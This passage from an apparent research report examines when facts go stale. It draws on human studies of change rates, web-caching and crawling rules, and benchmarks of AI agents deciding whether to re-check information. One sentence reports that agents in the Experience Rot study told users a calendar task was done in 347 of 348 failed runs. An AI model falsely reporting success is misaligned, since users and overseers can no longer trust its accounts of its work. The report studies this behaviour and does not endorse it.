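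Foucault and Meyniel's own results are more impressive. They asked 96 people to track a hidden quantity with a slider while a new observation appeared every 1.5 seconds. In one version, snowballs landed on a line and people estimated where the hidden thrower was standing. In the other, a hidden wheel produced blue or yellow circles, and people estimated the proportion of blue. The thrower occasionally moved, or the wheel changed, without warning. The correlation between people's estimates and the best possible estimates was 0.96 for the snowballs and 0.80 for the wheel.

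The researchers also measured how far each observation moved the slider, as a share of the distance between the old estimate and the new observation. For the snowballs, this share jumped almost to 1 right after a change, meaning that people almost entirely dropped their old estimate. For the wheel, where a single circle gives little information, the share rose less steeply and was still higher than usual eight observations later. In both cases people behaved much like an ideal learner.

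These findings are compatible with the errors that Glaze and colleagues found. Nearly all of their participants also adapted, acting on a higher rate when the true rate was higher, but they did not adapt enough. Foucault and Meyniel measured how people respond once they see evidence of a change. A person deciding whether to re-check a hotel price has no such evidence, because they see the new price only if they look. They need to know how often to expect a change, which the snowball task did not test.

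Behrens and colleagues' participants also experienced a large contrast, between many changes and none. People can miss smaller contrasts. Weiss, Chambon and colleagues (2021), in *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*, secretly varied the chance of a reversal between 8.3% and 16.7% per trial, and their 24 participants did not adjust. A doubling like this would halve the right time to wait before re-checking information.

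Weiss and colleagues' main finding is that how often people think things change depends on what they are doing. Participants saw tilted bars, which they were told to treat as cards from one of two decks. In one condition they watched the cards and named the deck. In the other they tried to draw cards from a target deck by working out which of two keys to press. In both conditions the correct answer reversed on 12.5% of trials on average, and the cards carried the same amount of information. Yet people acted as if the chance of a reversal was 19.1% when they watched and 11.5% when they chose.

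If a hotel changes its price every 24 hours, these errors would lead a person who only watches the price to think it changes every 16 hours, and a person who acts on it to think it changes every 26 hours. Their re-check thresholds would be about 1.7 and 2.7 hours, compared with the correct 2.5. The hotel example extrapolates from a small laboratory study, but the study's comparison between watching and acting was well controlled. In a further group of 25 people, predicting the next deck instead of naming the last one made no difference, which suggests that the difference between watching and acting came from control over the cards.

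### How often people look at dials

In all these experiments, the researchers decided when people saw new information. Studies of instrument monitoring are more like re-checking, because observers choose which dial to look at and miss the others while they do.

In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (1966), a report for NASA, Senders, Elkind and colleagues trained people to watch six dials and respond whenever a pointer passed a limit, and filmed their eyes. Each pointer moved with a different bandwidth, which is the highest frequency in its movement. According to signal theory, an observer who looks at regular intervals must look at least twice per cycle of that frequency to reconstruct the movement. The table compares this requirement with how often three observers looked, on average, after about ten hours of practice. The researchers adjusted the counts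 upwards for repeat looks at the same dial, which the film could not show separately.

| Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Looks per second required | Looks per second made | Made ÷ required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 3.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.1 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The observers looked at the slowest dial nearly four times as often as they needed to, and at the fastest one slightly less often than they needed to. These errors are in the same direction as those in the laboratory tasks, although the error on the fast side is much smaller.

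A wrong belief about the dials' speeds is only one possible cause. Senders and colleagues suggest that observers forgot the reading of a slow dial before it was due for another look. That would be a good reason to look again, unrelated to the change rate, but it would not apply to an agent with a stored record. Observers may also have seen how fast a pointer was moving, not just where it was, and so needed fewer looks at the fast dials. The signals may not have been equally strong, which would make the requirement in the table slightly wrong.

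Training can also remove the bias, at least in an easier task. In an earlier study with four dials, Senders' observers at first looked too often at the slow dials and too seldom at the fast ones, but the bias disappeared within five hours. The later observers still showed it after twice as much practice. They had two more dials to watch, and their slowest dial moved more slowly than any in the earlier study.

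The original study had only three observers, but a modern replication supports its result. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, showed 86 students videos of six dials with the same bandwidths as in the original and tracked their eyes. The pattern closely resembled the original. In both studies, people made about 0.6 more looks per second for each additional cycle per second of bandwidth. This figure can't be compared directly with the theoretical value of 2, because it leaves out repeat looks at the same dial. The replication also found that whether people looked at a dial depended on its pointer's position and speed at that moment, so they did not look at fixed intervals.

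In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) suspected that people can tell how fast a dial's pointer is moving before they look directly at it, because they see the movement from the corner of the eye. They had 33 students watch dials both normally and through a moving window that hid every dial except the one they were looking at. With the window, the students no longer divided their looks effectively between fast and slow dials.

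So part of what looked like knowledge of the dials' speeds was a response to visible motion. A traveller who checked a hotel's price earlier gets no such cue when the price changes on the booking site. They have to rely on what they have learned about the hotel, and the experiment with the window suggests that such knowledge is weak on its own. However, the students had practised for only about a minute, and operators with years of experience may know their instruments much better.

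### From seconds to prices and policies

Most of these experiments involved changes within seconds or minutes, whereas hotel prices change over hours or days and refund policies over months or years. The bins are a partial exception, because their rate of change was a chance per draw, and a draw could stand for a second or a month. Wang and colleagues also cite similar neglect of the system in business tasks such as demand forecasting and pricing, and Li and colleagues describe it in a forecasting study where the quantity changed continuously instead of switching between two states.

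Real cases are harder to use as evidence. Massey and Wu mention that Xerox moved resources into a method of making semiconductors that did not take over, and that the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad. Xerox overreacted to signs of change and Schwinn underreacted, and both errors are consistent with system neglect. But such examples are easy to find in hindsight, and Massey and Wu advise caution.

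The sizes of the errors clearly do not carry over to all kinds of facts. Consider a share price that changes every minute and a law that changes every five years. If people shrank this difference in the same way that the dot-watchers shrank a twentyfold difference to threefold, someone who was right about the law would think the share price changed about once a week, which nobody believes. People know a good deal about some kinds of facts without having to learn it trial by trial, and the experiments deliberately excluded such knowledge.

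The errors are more likely to persist among facts of the same kind. A traveller may know roughly how often hotels change their prices but not that one hotel changes them hourly and another once a season. If they treat both as ordinary hotels, they will check the first too late and the second too early. This is a sensible guess without other information, but a mistake if they have seen each hotel's record and given it too little weight, as people did with the rates of change shown on screen in Massey and Wu's study.

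Whether people overestimate or underestimate a rate of change depends on the other rates they compare it with. In the brain-imaging study, where rates ran from 1% to 10%, people treated a 5% chance of a switch almost exactly as 5%. In the triangles task, where rates ran up to 95%, they probably treated it as far higher. The tasks differ in other ways, but this contrast is what we would expect if people shift their estimate of each rate towards the middle of the range they know. So we can't assume that people always re-check hotel prices too late or policies too early.

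A simple, direct test would be to ask people how often particular prices, timetables and policies change, and compare their answers with records of actual changes. None of the experiments described here did this, so the evidence supports a general tendency for people to respond too little to differences in change rate, but not a specific correction factor for any particular price or policy.

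## What tracking the real rate of change requires

An agent can often work out how frequently prices and policies change without relying on people's beliefs. It can use a record of past changes or an expiry time from the publisher, and the re-check rule turns the resulting rate into a threshold. But rates are harder to measure than they seem, and many facts have no single rate.

### Estimating a rate from past changes

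Facts look more stable than they are when their rate of change is estimated in the obvious way, by checking at regular intervals and dividing the total time by the number of changes found. Grimes and O'Brien (2008) explain why in *Microscale Evolution of Web Pages*. Someone who checks a price once a day and finds a new one cannot tell whether it changed once or five times since yesterday, so they count one change. More days of data do not help, because each day's count has the same fault.

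Suppose an agent looks up the hotel's price once a day for 100 days, and the price really changes once a day on average. The agent finds a new price on about 63 of those days and concludes that the price changes every 100/63 = 1.59 days, or 38 hours. Grimes and O’Brien use a corrected formula instead:

average time between changes = −1 / ln((T − X + 0.5) / (T + 0.5))

Here T is the number of looks and X is the number that found a change. The fraction is roughly the share of days on which nothing changed. If the rate is constant, that share should be exp(−λ), so its negative logarithm gives λ. The halves keep the formula working when every look finds a change. With T = 100 and X = 63, the estimated average time between changes is 1.01 days, very close to the true value.

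With an interval of 38 hours, the threshold would be 4.0 hours instead of 2.53, so the agent would answer from memory at noon. The simple count is even less accurate for facts that change faster. A price that changes every six hours would differ on about 98 of the 100 days, so it would appear to change every 24.5 hours. A fourfold difference in change rate between two hotels would appear to be only about 1.6-fold. An agent that counted this way would respond too little to such differences, as people do, though for a different reason.

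The correction made a large difference in Grimes and O'Brien's data. They visited thousands of fast-changing web pages every hour. Fewer than 5% of the pages had changed at every visit, but by the corrected formula, up to a quarter changed on average at least once an hour.

Some researchers counted a page as changed when a digital fingerprint of its whole content differed enough from the previous one. They wondered whether pages that update every hour give users anything new. An agent has the same problem if a booking page rotates its photographs every hour but keeps its price for a week, so it should record changes in the price rather than in the whole page.

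### Facts with little or no history

Past rates of change don't help identify outdated facts when no change has ever been recorded. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much this matters for facts that a model learned in training. The researchers could verify only 20% of the questions. Checking the facts with the highest past change rates caught 49% of the outdated ones, compared with 20% for a random choice. But for facts with no recorded change, the past rate did no better than chance. The paper's own detector, called a drift probe, caught 63% overall, so a model can provide useful signs of staleness that its facts' histories do not.

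Another option is to borrow a rate from similar facts. Suppose hotels in a city change their prices once a day on average, and the agent gives this as much weight as four days of watching one hotel. If it sees every change, a reasonable estimate for a particular hotel is

λ = (4 + changes seen) / (4 + days watched), in changes per day

After two days without a change, the estimate is 4/6 changes per day, or one every 36 hours. After 40 days with two changes, it is 6/44, or one every 7.3 days. The agent relies mostly on the rate for a typical hotel at first, then increasingly on the hotel's own record. The right starting weight for the typical rate depends on how much hotels differ. If they all behave alike, a weight of four days is too little.

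Developers of caches, which store earlier results for reuse, often use broad categories for how long a result stays valid. *ToolCaching* (2026) notes that an encyclopedia result may stay valid for weeks, while financial data or a sensor reading may expire in seconds. In *Cortex* (2025), a language model scores each result from 1 to 10 for how long it should stay valid, and the score influences when the stored copy expires. This works for new facts, but the score is a judgement, not a measurement, and a ten-point scale is coarse. If the scale ran in equal ratios from facts that change every minute to facts that change every ten years, each step would multiply the interval by more than five, so a score that was off by one would make the time between checks more than five times too long or too short.

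### Expiry times and the 10% rule

The publisher of a fact often knows best how long it will last. Web servers can attach an expiry time to a page, and *RFC 9111*, by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, sets the standard that browsers and other caches follow. If a server gives a page a lifetime of 3,600 seconds, a cache can reuse its copy for that hour, but afterwards it must normally check with the server first. Unlike this report, the standard calls a copy "stale" once its lifetime is over, even if the page has not changed.

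Many servers give no expiry time, and the cache may then estimate one. If the server gives the time of the page's last change, the standard encourages the cache to reuse its copy for no more than a fraction of the time since then, typically 10%. A copy of a page that last changed ten days ago could be reused for up to one more day.

The time since the last change makes no difference in the formula for *p* because the formula assumes the rate is known. When the rate is unknown, a long quiet period is evidence that it is low. If the page last changed ten days ago, a fair guess is that it changes about every ten days. The chance of a change in the next day is then 1 − exp(−0.1) = 0.095, just under the hotel assistant's limit of 0.1. The 10% rule therefore suits someone for whom a stale answer is about ten times as bad as a lookup. For someone with c/L = 0.01, the fraction should be about 1%.

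The rule is a poor substitute for a proper history because it relies only on the most recent change. The reuse time it allows can therefore vary widely even when the hotel's average rate of price changes stays the same. If the hotel changed its price ten minutes before the assistant's lookup, the rule would allow reuse for one minute. If the hotel had not changed its price for three days, the rule would allow reuse for 7.2 hours, almost three times the right threshold.

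The standard also has a useful rule for agents, which is that a cache without a clock must check with the server before every reuse. This is the cautious approach when the elapsed time is unknown, whereas language models without timestamps often behave as if no time has passed.

The standard also separates facts from preferences. The server specifies how long the information should last, and the user's software can add its own requirements. For example, it can accept a copy that expired up to a minute ago, or require one that will stay fresh for another 40 minutes, which would suit a user who plans to book at 12:40. A server can also forbid any reuse after expiry. Fielding and colleagues reserve this for cases where skipping the check could cause real trouble, such as a financial transaction that silently fails.

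An expiry time is still only a forecast. Website operators generally set it expecting nothing important to change before then, but a hotel may base it on its server's workload rather than on how often its prices change.

### When elapsed time misleads

Some facts change only at certain times, and for these the hours since the last lookup can be a bad guide. The formula for *p* needs only a small repair:

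p = 1 − exp(−expected number of changes between lookup and use)

If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the expected number of changes over time t is λt. When the rate varies, an agent has to add it up over the actual period, including any stretches when it is zero.

A share's closing price in New York, looked up when the market closes at 16:00 on Friday, is still the latest closing price when trading resumes at 9:30 on Monday, 65.5 hours later. But if the user wants the current trading price, that figure is probably wrong within a minute of the opening. An agent relying on the price's average rate of change would keep checking all weekend, so it needs the exchange's calendar.

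Similarly, an assistant that looks up a football score in the 85th minute should look again ten minutes later, but if it first looks up the score just after the final whistle, it never needs to check again.

When updates follow a schedule, relying on their average rate can make the assistant check too late or too often. If the hotel sets a new price at ten every morning, it changes its price once a day on average, so the threshold is still 2.53 hours. The assistant would reuse the 9:00 price until 11:32, although it is wrong from 10:00. If the assistant looked at 10:05 and the user kept asking, it would make nine unnecessary lookups before the next change. If it knew the schedule, it would need only one lookup a day, just after ten.

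Some web pages change on a schedule. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, visited about 720,000 pages on 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched those expected from random changes at a constant rate. But daily visits cannot show what time of day a page changes. Grimes and O'Brien, who visited every hour, found many pages that changed at intervals of exactly 24 hours, and nearly 20% of their pages fitted a regular hourly pattern better than a random one. Pages also changed less often at night and at weekends, local time. A constant rate is therefore a fair approximation over days and weeks, but an agent that decides within a single day, as the hotel assistant does, should first check for a schedule.

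### When there are too few checks to go round

The re-check rule assumes that each lookup is bought separately, but sometimes the number of lookups is fixed, for example because a data provider limits how often a customer may query it. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that when every web page matters equally, checking all pages equally often is better than checking the pages that change most often the most.

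They measured average freshness, the share of stored copies that match their sources, averaged over time. Just after a check a copy is certainly right, and after a time *s* it is still right with probability exp(−λs). If checks come *f* times a day at even intervals, the average over the interval is

freshness = (1 − exp(−λ/f)) / (λ/f)

Take their example of one page that changes nine times a day and another that changes once, and allow one check a day in total. The formula gives these results:

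| Use of the one daily check | Slow page | Fast page | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the slow page | 0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Each page every two days | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| In proportion to change (90% fast, 10% slow) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

This is because a fresh copy of the fast page soon goes stale. Cho and Garcia-Molina explain it with a simpler model, in which the slow page changes exactly once a day at an unknown moment. If someone checks it at midday, there is a one in two chance that it has already changed, in which case the new copy stays fresh for the remaining half day. The expected gain is a quarter of a day of freshness. The fast page changes once in every ninth of a day, so a check halfway through one of those intervals has an expected gain of only 1/36 of a day.

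More checks weaken this result but do not remove it. With ten checks a day, the best split is about seven for the fast page and three for the slow one, rather than the nine and one that would match their rates of change. If five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day and share five daily checks, the best allocation is 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 checks respectively, so the fastest page gets none. For a collection of 100 million web pages, each checked once a month on average, Cho and Garcia-Molina estimated that average freshness would be 0.12 with checks in proportion to change, 0.57 with equal checks and 0.62 with the best allocation.

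This makes one human error look less harmful. If people underestimated a ninefold difference as much as the dot-watchers in Glaze and colleagues' experiment underestimated a twentyfold one, they would think the fast page changes about 2.3 times as often as the slow one. Dividing ten checks in that proportion would give seven to the fast page and three to the slow one, which is the best split. But this is luck, because with one check a day the same proportions give a freshness of 0.18, well short of 0.32.

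The freshness formula gives the fast page some of the single daily check once it is about 2.4 times as important as the slow one, and all of it once it is about nine times as important. *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling* (Azar, Horvitz and colleagues, 2018) solves the general case, with any number of pages and any mix of importance and change rates. The best policy ignores a page only if its importance divided by its change rate falls below a cutoff, which depends on how many checks are available. Importance can mean how often users ask for the page. This solution gives each page its own fixed rate of checks, but *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* points out that the total load is uneven, so a crawler needs enough capacity for the peaks.

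Stakes also have a different effect if stale information does more harm the longer it has been out of date. Cho and Garcia-Molina considered this case. For the same five pages, the best number of checks then rises with the change rate, but only from 0.84 to 1.09 a day, so the pages are still checked almost equally often.

All of these results are about refreshing copies before anyone asks. An agent that checks in response to a question uses the answer at once, so it need not care how soon the answer expires. Suppose it last saw both pages a day ago, a user asks about both, and there is time to check only one. The slow page has changed with probability 0.63 and the fast one almost certainly has, so the agent should check the fast one. The web-crawling advice to ignore fast-changing facts would therefore be backwards for an assistant's tool calls.

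### ChurnBench and the freshness error

To find out whether refreshing works in practice, a developer has to separate answers that went out of date from answers that were never right. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) simulates a company for this purpose. An agent answers questions about the company's software licences, using a data warehouse, a store of current records, a web service and a set of contracts. The simulator runs day by day and records every change in an append-only ledger. The ledger for the published runs has 56,370 entries. Most record software use, but they also include 605 licence reassignments, 237 staff departures, 77 price changes and 27 contract renewals.

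With a full ledger, a program can work out the correct answer for any moment in the simulation without a human or model judge. These answers could also provide training signals that do not depend on people's sense of time. Singh and colleagues use the ledger to grade each answer twice, once as of the question and once as of the last refresh of the agent's data. An answer that is wrong as of the question but right as of the last refresh is a freshness error, and one that is wrong at both times is a reasoning error.

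In the hotel example, suppose the price rises from $180 to $195 at 11:00. If an assistant says at noon that two nights cost $360, it has made a freshness error that a new lookup would have prevented. Answering $540 would be a reasoning error, which a new lookup wouldn't fix.

The system that Singh and colleagues tested kept copies of the data and renewed records of staff and licence assignments every day, prices every week and contract terms every 30 days. The researchers expected errors to increase with the age of the cache, meaning the time since the system first built its copies. Out of 180 questions, the agent made 7 freshness errors with a cache 1 day old, 4 at 14 days and 4 at 28 days. The age of the cache made no visible difference because the system had since renewed most of the copies, so that the staff records in a 28-day-old cache, for example, were one day old.

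They then turned the scheduled refresh off. At 28 days the number of freshness errors rose from 4 to 45, and the share of correct answers fell from 65.0% to 36.7%. The errors at 28 days came from these kinds of data:

| Data | Refresh interval | Errors with refresh on | Errors with refresh off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff status | 1 day | 0 | 15 |
| Licence assignments | 1 day | 0 | 10 |
| Prices | 7 days | 4 | 20 |
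| Contract terms | 30 days | 0 | 0 |

The contract terms were 29 days old in both conditions and caused no errors, because contracts rarely change, so the age of a copy does not predict errors by itself. Nor does the change rate, since staff records change often but caused no errors as long as the system renewed them daily. Singh and colleagues conclude that the product of the refresh interval and the change rate, the λt of the re-check rule, predicts errors. They advise developers to set refresh intervals from measured change rates, not from intuitions about which data are important.

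At one day, the agent made the same seven errors with the refresh on or off. Six involved prices and one involved contract terms, and neither was due for a refresh within a day. This explains the result better than Singh and colleagues' claim that nothing had had time to change, since seven stale answers show that something had.

The jump from 4 to 45 is too large to be chance, and the four runs behind it (refresh on and off, at 1 and 28 days) differed only in the refresh setting and the age of the cache. The flat series of 7, 4 and 4 is weaker evidence because the counts are small and the model's reasoning mode was on for the 14-day test but off for the other two. The count at 28 days was 4 in either mode, though. The study also used one model, one simulated company and partly guessed change rates, so it cannot show how common freshness errors are in real companies. It also did not vary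 the refresh intervals or weigh the errors against the cost of refreshing. Singh and colleagues plan to do that next.

### Facts that events make stale

ChurnBench shows what regular refreshing can achieve when the agent can look everything up again. But much of what an assistant knows comes from the user, and the assistant often has no way to look it up. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, says they broke a leg yesterday. The second remark doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should take the injury into account. The number of months in between is irrelevant, as is how often people usually change how they travel.

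Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such scenarios and tested models available in early 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, giving acceptable answers to 55.2% of the questions. When a newer fact of the same kind had replaced an older one, such as a new home city, and the question asked directly whether the old fact still held, the model was right 92% of the time. When the question took the old fact for granted, it was right only 30% of the time. They also built a memory system that looks for outdated facts whenever new information arrives and marks them before anyone asks. With this system, the score of the much weaker GPT-4o-mini rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. Stronger models have come out since, but the result still suggests that the arrival of new information is a good time to check which stored facts it affects.

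An agent that has re-checked a fact may still use the old value, because both values are now in its memory. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 real facts that had changed over the years, such as which team an athlete plays for. A system that stored every version and searched by similarity returned an outdated one first for 53% of the questions, since old and new versions match the question about equally well. Choosing the newer of the top two results raised the share of questions with the current version in first place from 46.4% to 92.5%. But the models still read the old version alongside the new one, and one of the two models tested answered worse than before. Overwriting the old version avoids this conflict if the system can tell that two statements are about the same fact. A system that matched exact names put the current version first 97.2% of the time, but only 16.9%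 of the time when later statements shortened the names. *StaleBench* tests whether an agent uses the newest value it has, not whether it should re-check.

Some sources can notify an agent when they change, so the agent does not have to guess. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) tested three models on 40 tasks in which files changed immediately after an agent read them. When the old text stayed in the conversation, the models got 15 to 24 tasks right. An alert that the file had changed raised this to between 23 and 31. The paper's own system tracks which file each passage came from and corrects or removes the passage when the file changes. With this system, all three models got all 40 tasks right. It could detect the changes because the edits went through software it was monitoring. Other sources, such as hotels changing their prices, do not notify every agent that has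 checked them, so the agent must still decide how often to check again.

Later news can also invalidate a decision that was right when the agent made it. In an example from *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, an assistant picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the grid operator announces substation work that will cut off power to the restaurant's district from 19:50. The announcement does not mention the restaurant, so a search for the restaurant's name would miss it. The paper proposes having the model, when it decides, list the events that would spoil the decision, and then matching incoming news against that list.

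The models in the study changed their decision in at least 90% of cases after receiving decisive news of this kind. Their mistakes were mostly about timing. When a disruption would end before a plan began, Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B always abandoned the plan, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always kept it. Weaker models reacted to the announcement of a change without accounting for when it applied, much as the models in Su and colleagues' study checked the clock and still treated a past appointment as upcoming.

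### Unknown rates, shifting rates and costs

Even a carefully measured rate of change describes the past. If a hotel changed its price 100 times in 100 days and then changes it every hour during a festival, two days into the festival a complete record shows 148 changes in 102 days, or one every 16.5 hours. With c/L = 0.1, an agent using that rate would re-check after 1.7 hours when it should do so after about six minutes. A shorter record adapts faster but gives a less steady estimate. Using only the last two days would give the right rate during the festival, but in an ordinary week, a hotel that averages one change a day has a 14% chance of making none in two days, and the agent would then conclude that the price never changes.

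Errors can also persist because the agent learns how often a fact changes only by checking it. If it overestimates the rate, its frequent checks soon reveal the error, but an agent that wrongly believes a fact is stable seldom checks it and may give many stale answers before discovering the mistake. An occasional check can therefore be worthwhile even when the re-check rule alone would not justify it, at least for facts the agent will need again.

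A record of changes doesn't show how much a wrong answer matters, which can move the threshold for rechecking the same hotel from minutes to most of a day. ChurnBench's weekly refresh of prices led to four wrong answers in 180. That may be fine for a manager who wants a rough idea of spending but unacceptable for one who is about to pay an invoice, so a developer has to ask the people who use the answers how accurate they need to be.

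## What human staleness labels record

Cheng and colleagues asked people whether, given a conversation and a time gap, the assistant should call the tool again or answer directly. This is simpler than asking separately how often they think hotel prices change and how much a wrong price would matter to them. The answers make up TicToc, a dataset for comparing agents' decisions with what Cheng and colleagues call human time perception. They released a first version in October 2025 and published a larger one in the *Findings* of the ACL conference in July 2026. The labels are a good guide to whether people want a lookup in clear cases, but a poor guide to where the re-check threshold lies, and they contain very little information about how long the gap felt to anyone.

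### How Cheng and colleagues built TicToc

TicToc covers 76 scenarios, each with a tool that supplies one kind of information. Cheng and colleagues rated each scenario's time sensitivity by how quickly they expected the information to change, with 29 rated low, 25 medium and 22 high. For each scenario they wrote example conversations and had GPT-4o generate 50 more. They removed weak conversations, first with GPT-4.1 as a judge and then by hand, which left 1,864.

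In a typical conversation, the user asks for something, the assistant calls the tool and reports the result, and the user later asks a follow-up that the old result could answer. The follow-up may repeat the first question, compare two items or require a calculation, like the hotel guest's question about two nights. GPT-4o had instructions to avoid words such as "still" in the last message because they would hint that time had passed.

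Each conversation comes in three versions that differ only in the time of the last message. The gaps vary at random around these averages:

| Time sensitivity | Example | Short gap | Middle gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | University degree requirements | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Medium | Hotel availability and rates | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| High | A stock's buy and sell orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

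The hotel assistant's three-hour gap is therefore a typical TicToc sample. With three gaps for each conversation, there are 5,592 samples in all.

Students and workers from the crowdsourcing service Credamo supplied the labels. They saw the whole conversation with all three sets of timestamps, and a badge on the last message showed how much time had passed. For each time gap, they chose one of four answers: call the tool, answer directly, or lean towards either without being sure. Cheng and colleagues collected at least five answers per sample and averaged them on a scale from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool). They kept the 3,016 samples on which annotators agreed and discarded the other 46%.

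### How often models agreed with the labels

People wanted a lookup far more often than not, at least in the first version of TicToc, where they preferred one in 1,147 of 1,379 samples. A model that always called the tool would have matched 83% of those labels without considering time at all. (For the larger version, the paper's text appears to give the two classes each other's score ranges, so anyone who needs the class sizes should count them in the dataset.) Cheng and colleagues therefore score each class separately and take the average:

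normalized alignment rate = ½ × (share of "call the tool" samples on which the model calls it + share of "answer directly" samples on which it does not)

A model that always calls the tool now scores 50%, as does one that never calls it or tosses a coin.

Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models. Without timestamps, the best reached about 55%. The missing timestamps help explain this low score, because without them the three versions of a conversation are identical. A model can only guess from the scenario whether a follow-up came after three minutes or three days.

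With timestamps, no model reached 65%, the score a model would get by calling the tool on 70% of the samples where people wanted a lookup and 40% of those where they didn't. In the first version, which tested 12 models, adding timestamps made every model call tools more often in both groups. The presence of timestamps seems to have prompted more lookups regardless of what the timestamps showed.

The models' errors do not seem to come mainly from failing to subtract one timestamp from another. The annotators had a badge that showed them the elapsed time, and Cheng and colleagues gave the models the same help by writing the gap into the message ("2 minutes passed"). Most models did not improve, and the few that did gained at most one to four percentage points.

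Among other remedies, a reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. According to a co-author's summary of the paper by Cheng and colleagues, worked examples in the prompt helped only the strongest reasoning models, while training on the labels helped substantially. In the paper's first version, the researchers also tested one model, Qwen3-8B, with and without extended reasoning and found essentially no difference.

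Models also called tools more often in longer conversations. To separate length from time, Cheng and colleagues compared conversations with similar gaps, either about three minutes or about three days. In both groups, models still made more calls in longer conversations, and their agreement with people fell in the longest ones. Models may be using length to estimate elapsed time, but the comparison did not hold the scenario constant, so the longer conversations may also have been about things that need more tool calls. Length is a good guide to time for an agent that works without a break. The forum post *your agents are not time aware*, about coding agents on long tasks, reports a correlation of 0.91 between transcript length and true running time. Length is a poor guide when a user goes away for three days and sends one line on returning.

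### What newer models do

These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1, so the 65% ceiling is weak evidence about agents in late 2026. Newer studies use different tests, and their results are mixed.

Agents now seem to have more trouble using elapsed time than reading it. In the forum post's experiments, agents with a tool for reading elapsed time were almost always right about how long they had worked. In the appointment study by Su and colleagues, four reasoning models answered nearly every question about dates correctly when the dates were explicit. But in 116 of 346 later conversations, the models noted in their reasoning that an appointment had passed and still told the user to prepare for it. Longer absences did not help, since models given a clock reading by the software treated 18 of 93 appointments as upcoming after 30 days and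 30 of 93 after 120 days.

The error rate varied greatly between models. Among answers that followed a clock call, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this error in 20 of 24 cases and its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in none of 21. So language models don't inherently make this error, and a current model might do much better on TicToc than the 2025 models did.

Su and colleagues eliminated the error by having the software state that the date had passed, whereas stating the gap barely helped on TicToc. This is probably because a model told that an appointment has passed has nothing further to work out, while one told that three hours have passed must still decide how often hotel prices change and how bad a wrong one would be. Some of what looks like temporal blindness on TicToc may therefore come from models judging differently from the annotators how often things change or how much errors matter, or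 just from a default towards or against calling tools. In the first version, without timestamps, Ministral-8B called a tool on nearly every sample and OpenAI's models mostly refrained. A model with such a strong default will score close to 50% even if it reads every timestamp correctly.

Two other recent studies use no human labels and instead check what the agent achieved. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Recheck?*, built ten simulated phones, each with more than a year of messages, appointments and files. The agent's memory stopped at a certain date while the phone went on changing, and a task counted as done only if the phone ended up in the right state. Qwen3.8-Max completed 56.3% of the 513 tasks when it could use both memory and a search of the phone, 29.2% without memory and 18.1% without the search. On tasks where a newer entry on the phone had replaced what the agent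 remembered, it did better with each of the eight memory systems tested than with no memory, even though outdated memories might have misled it.

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with six other models. An agent first scheduled a calendar event. The calendar service then renamed a field from "attendees" to "guests" without notice, and the agent had to schedule another event. Across several such changes, agents with no earlier experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks when the documentation was complete, while agents whose experience predated the change succeeded in 26% to 49%. These agents searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, and in 347 of 348 failures they told the user that the task was done.

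The two results are compatible. On the phones, the agent had to find information for almost every task. In the calendar task, it had just made the same call successfully, so it had no such need. An agent may be less likely to re-check when it already has what looks like the answer. TicToc's follow-up questions resemble the calendar task in this respect, because the old result is always in the conversation.

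### Reading a gap and living through it

Annotators read the length of the gap on the badge and did not have to perceive any time passing, although the TicToc paper's title describes a comparison with human time perception. None of them had, for example, looked up a hotel price at nine, worked through the morning and come back at noon. Even the short pauses between the earlier messages were simulated from typical reading and typing speeds.

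The two situations can lead to different decisions. In the hotel example, the person without a clock answers from memory at noon because the three hours feel like about two. Someone with the same beliefs who reads "3 hours" on a badge checks again.

TicToc's labels come from people who read how much time had passed, so they should be largely free of the errors people make when they judge time without a clock. That makes the labels more useful to a developer who wants correct decisions, but a high alignment rate would not show that an agent shares people's sense of time. To test that, a study would have to leave people without a clock for a few hours and then ask them whether to look again, just as the retrospective experiments ask people to judge durations.

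Annotators saw the three written gaps for a conversation together, which may also have distorted their judgement, because people judge a quantity partly by comparing it with others they have in mind. Three minutes is the shortest of the three gaps for a hotel room and the middle one for a stock order. If annotators tended to answer directly at the shortest gap and call the tool at the longest, however long those gaps were, the labels would partly reflect which gaps Cheng and colleagues chose. Researchers could test for this by showing each annotator only one gap per conversation.

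### Beliefs about change and cost

With the elapsed time given, a label depends on two things that the annotator has to supply. Under the re-check rule, an annotator wants a lookup when

believed change rate × stated gap > −ln(1 − c/L)

where c/L is the annotator's own idea of what a lookup costs compared with a stale answer. The survey asked for neither quantity, and a label cannot separate them.

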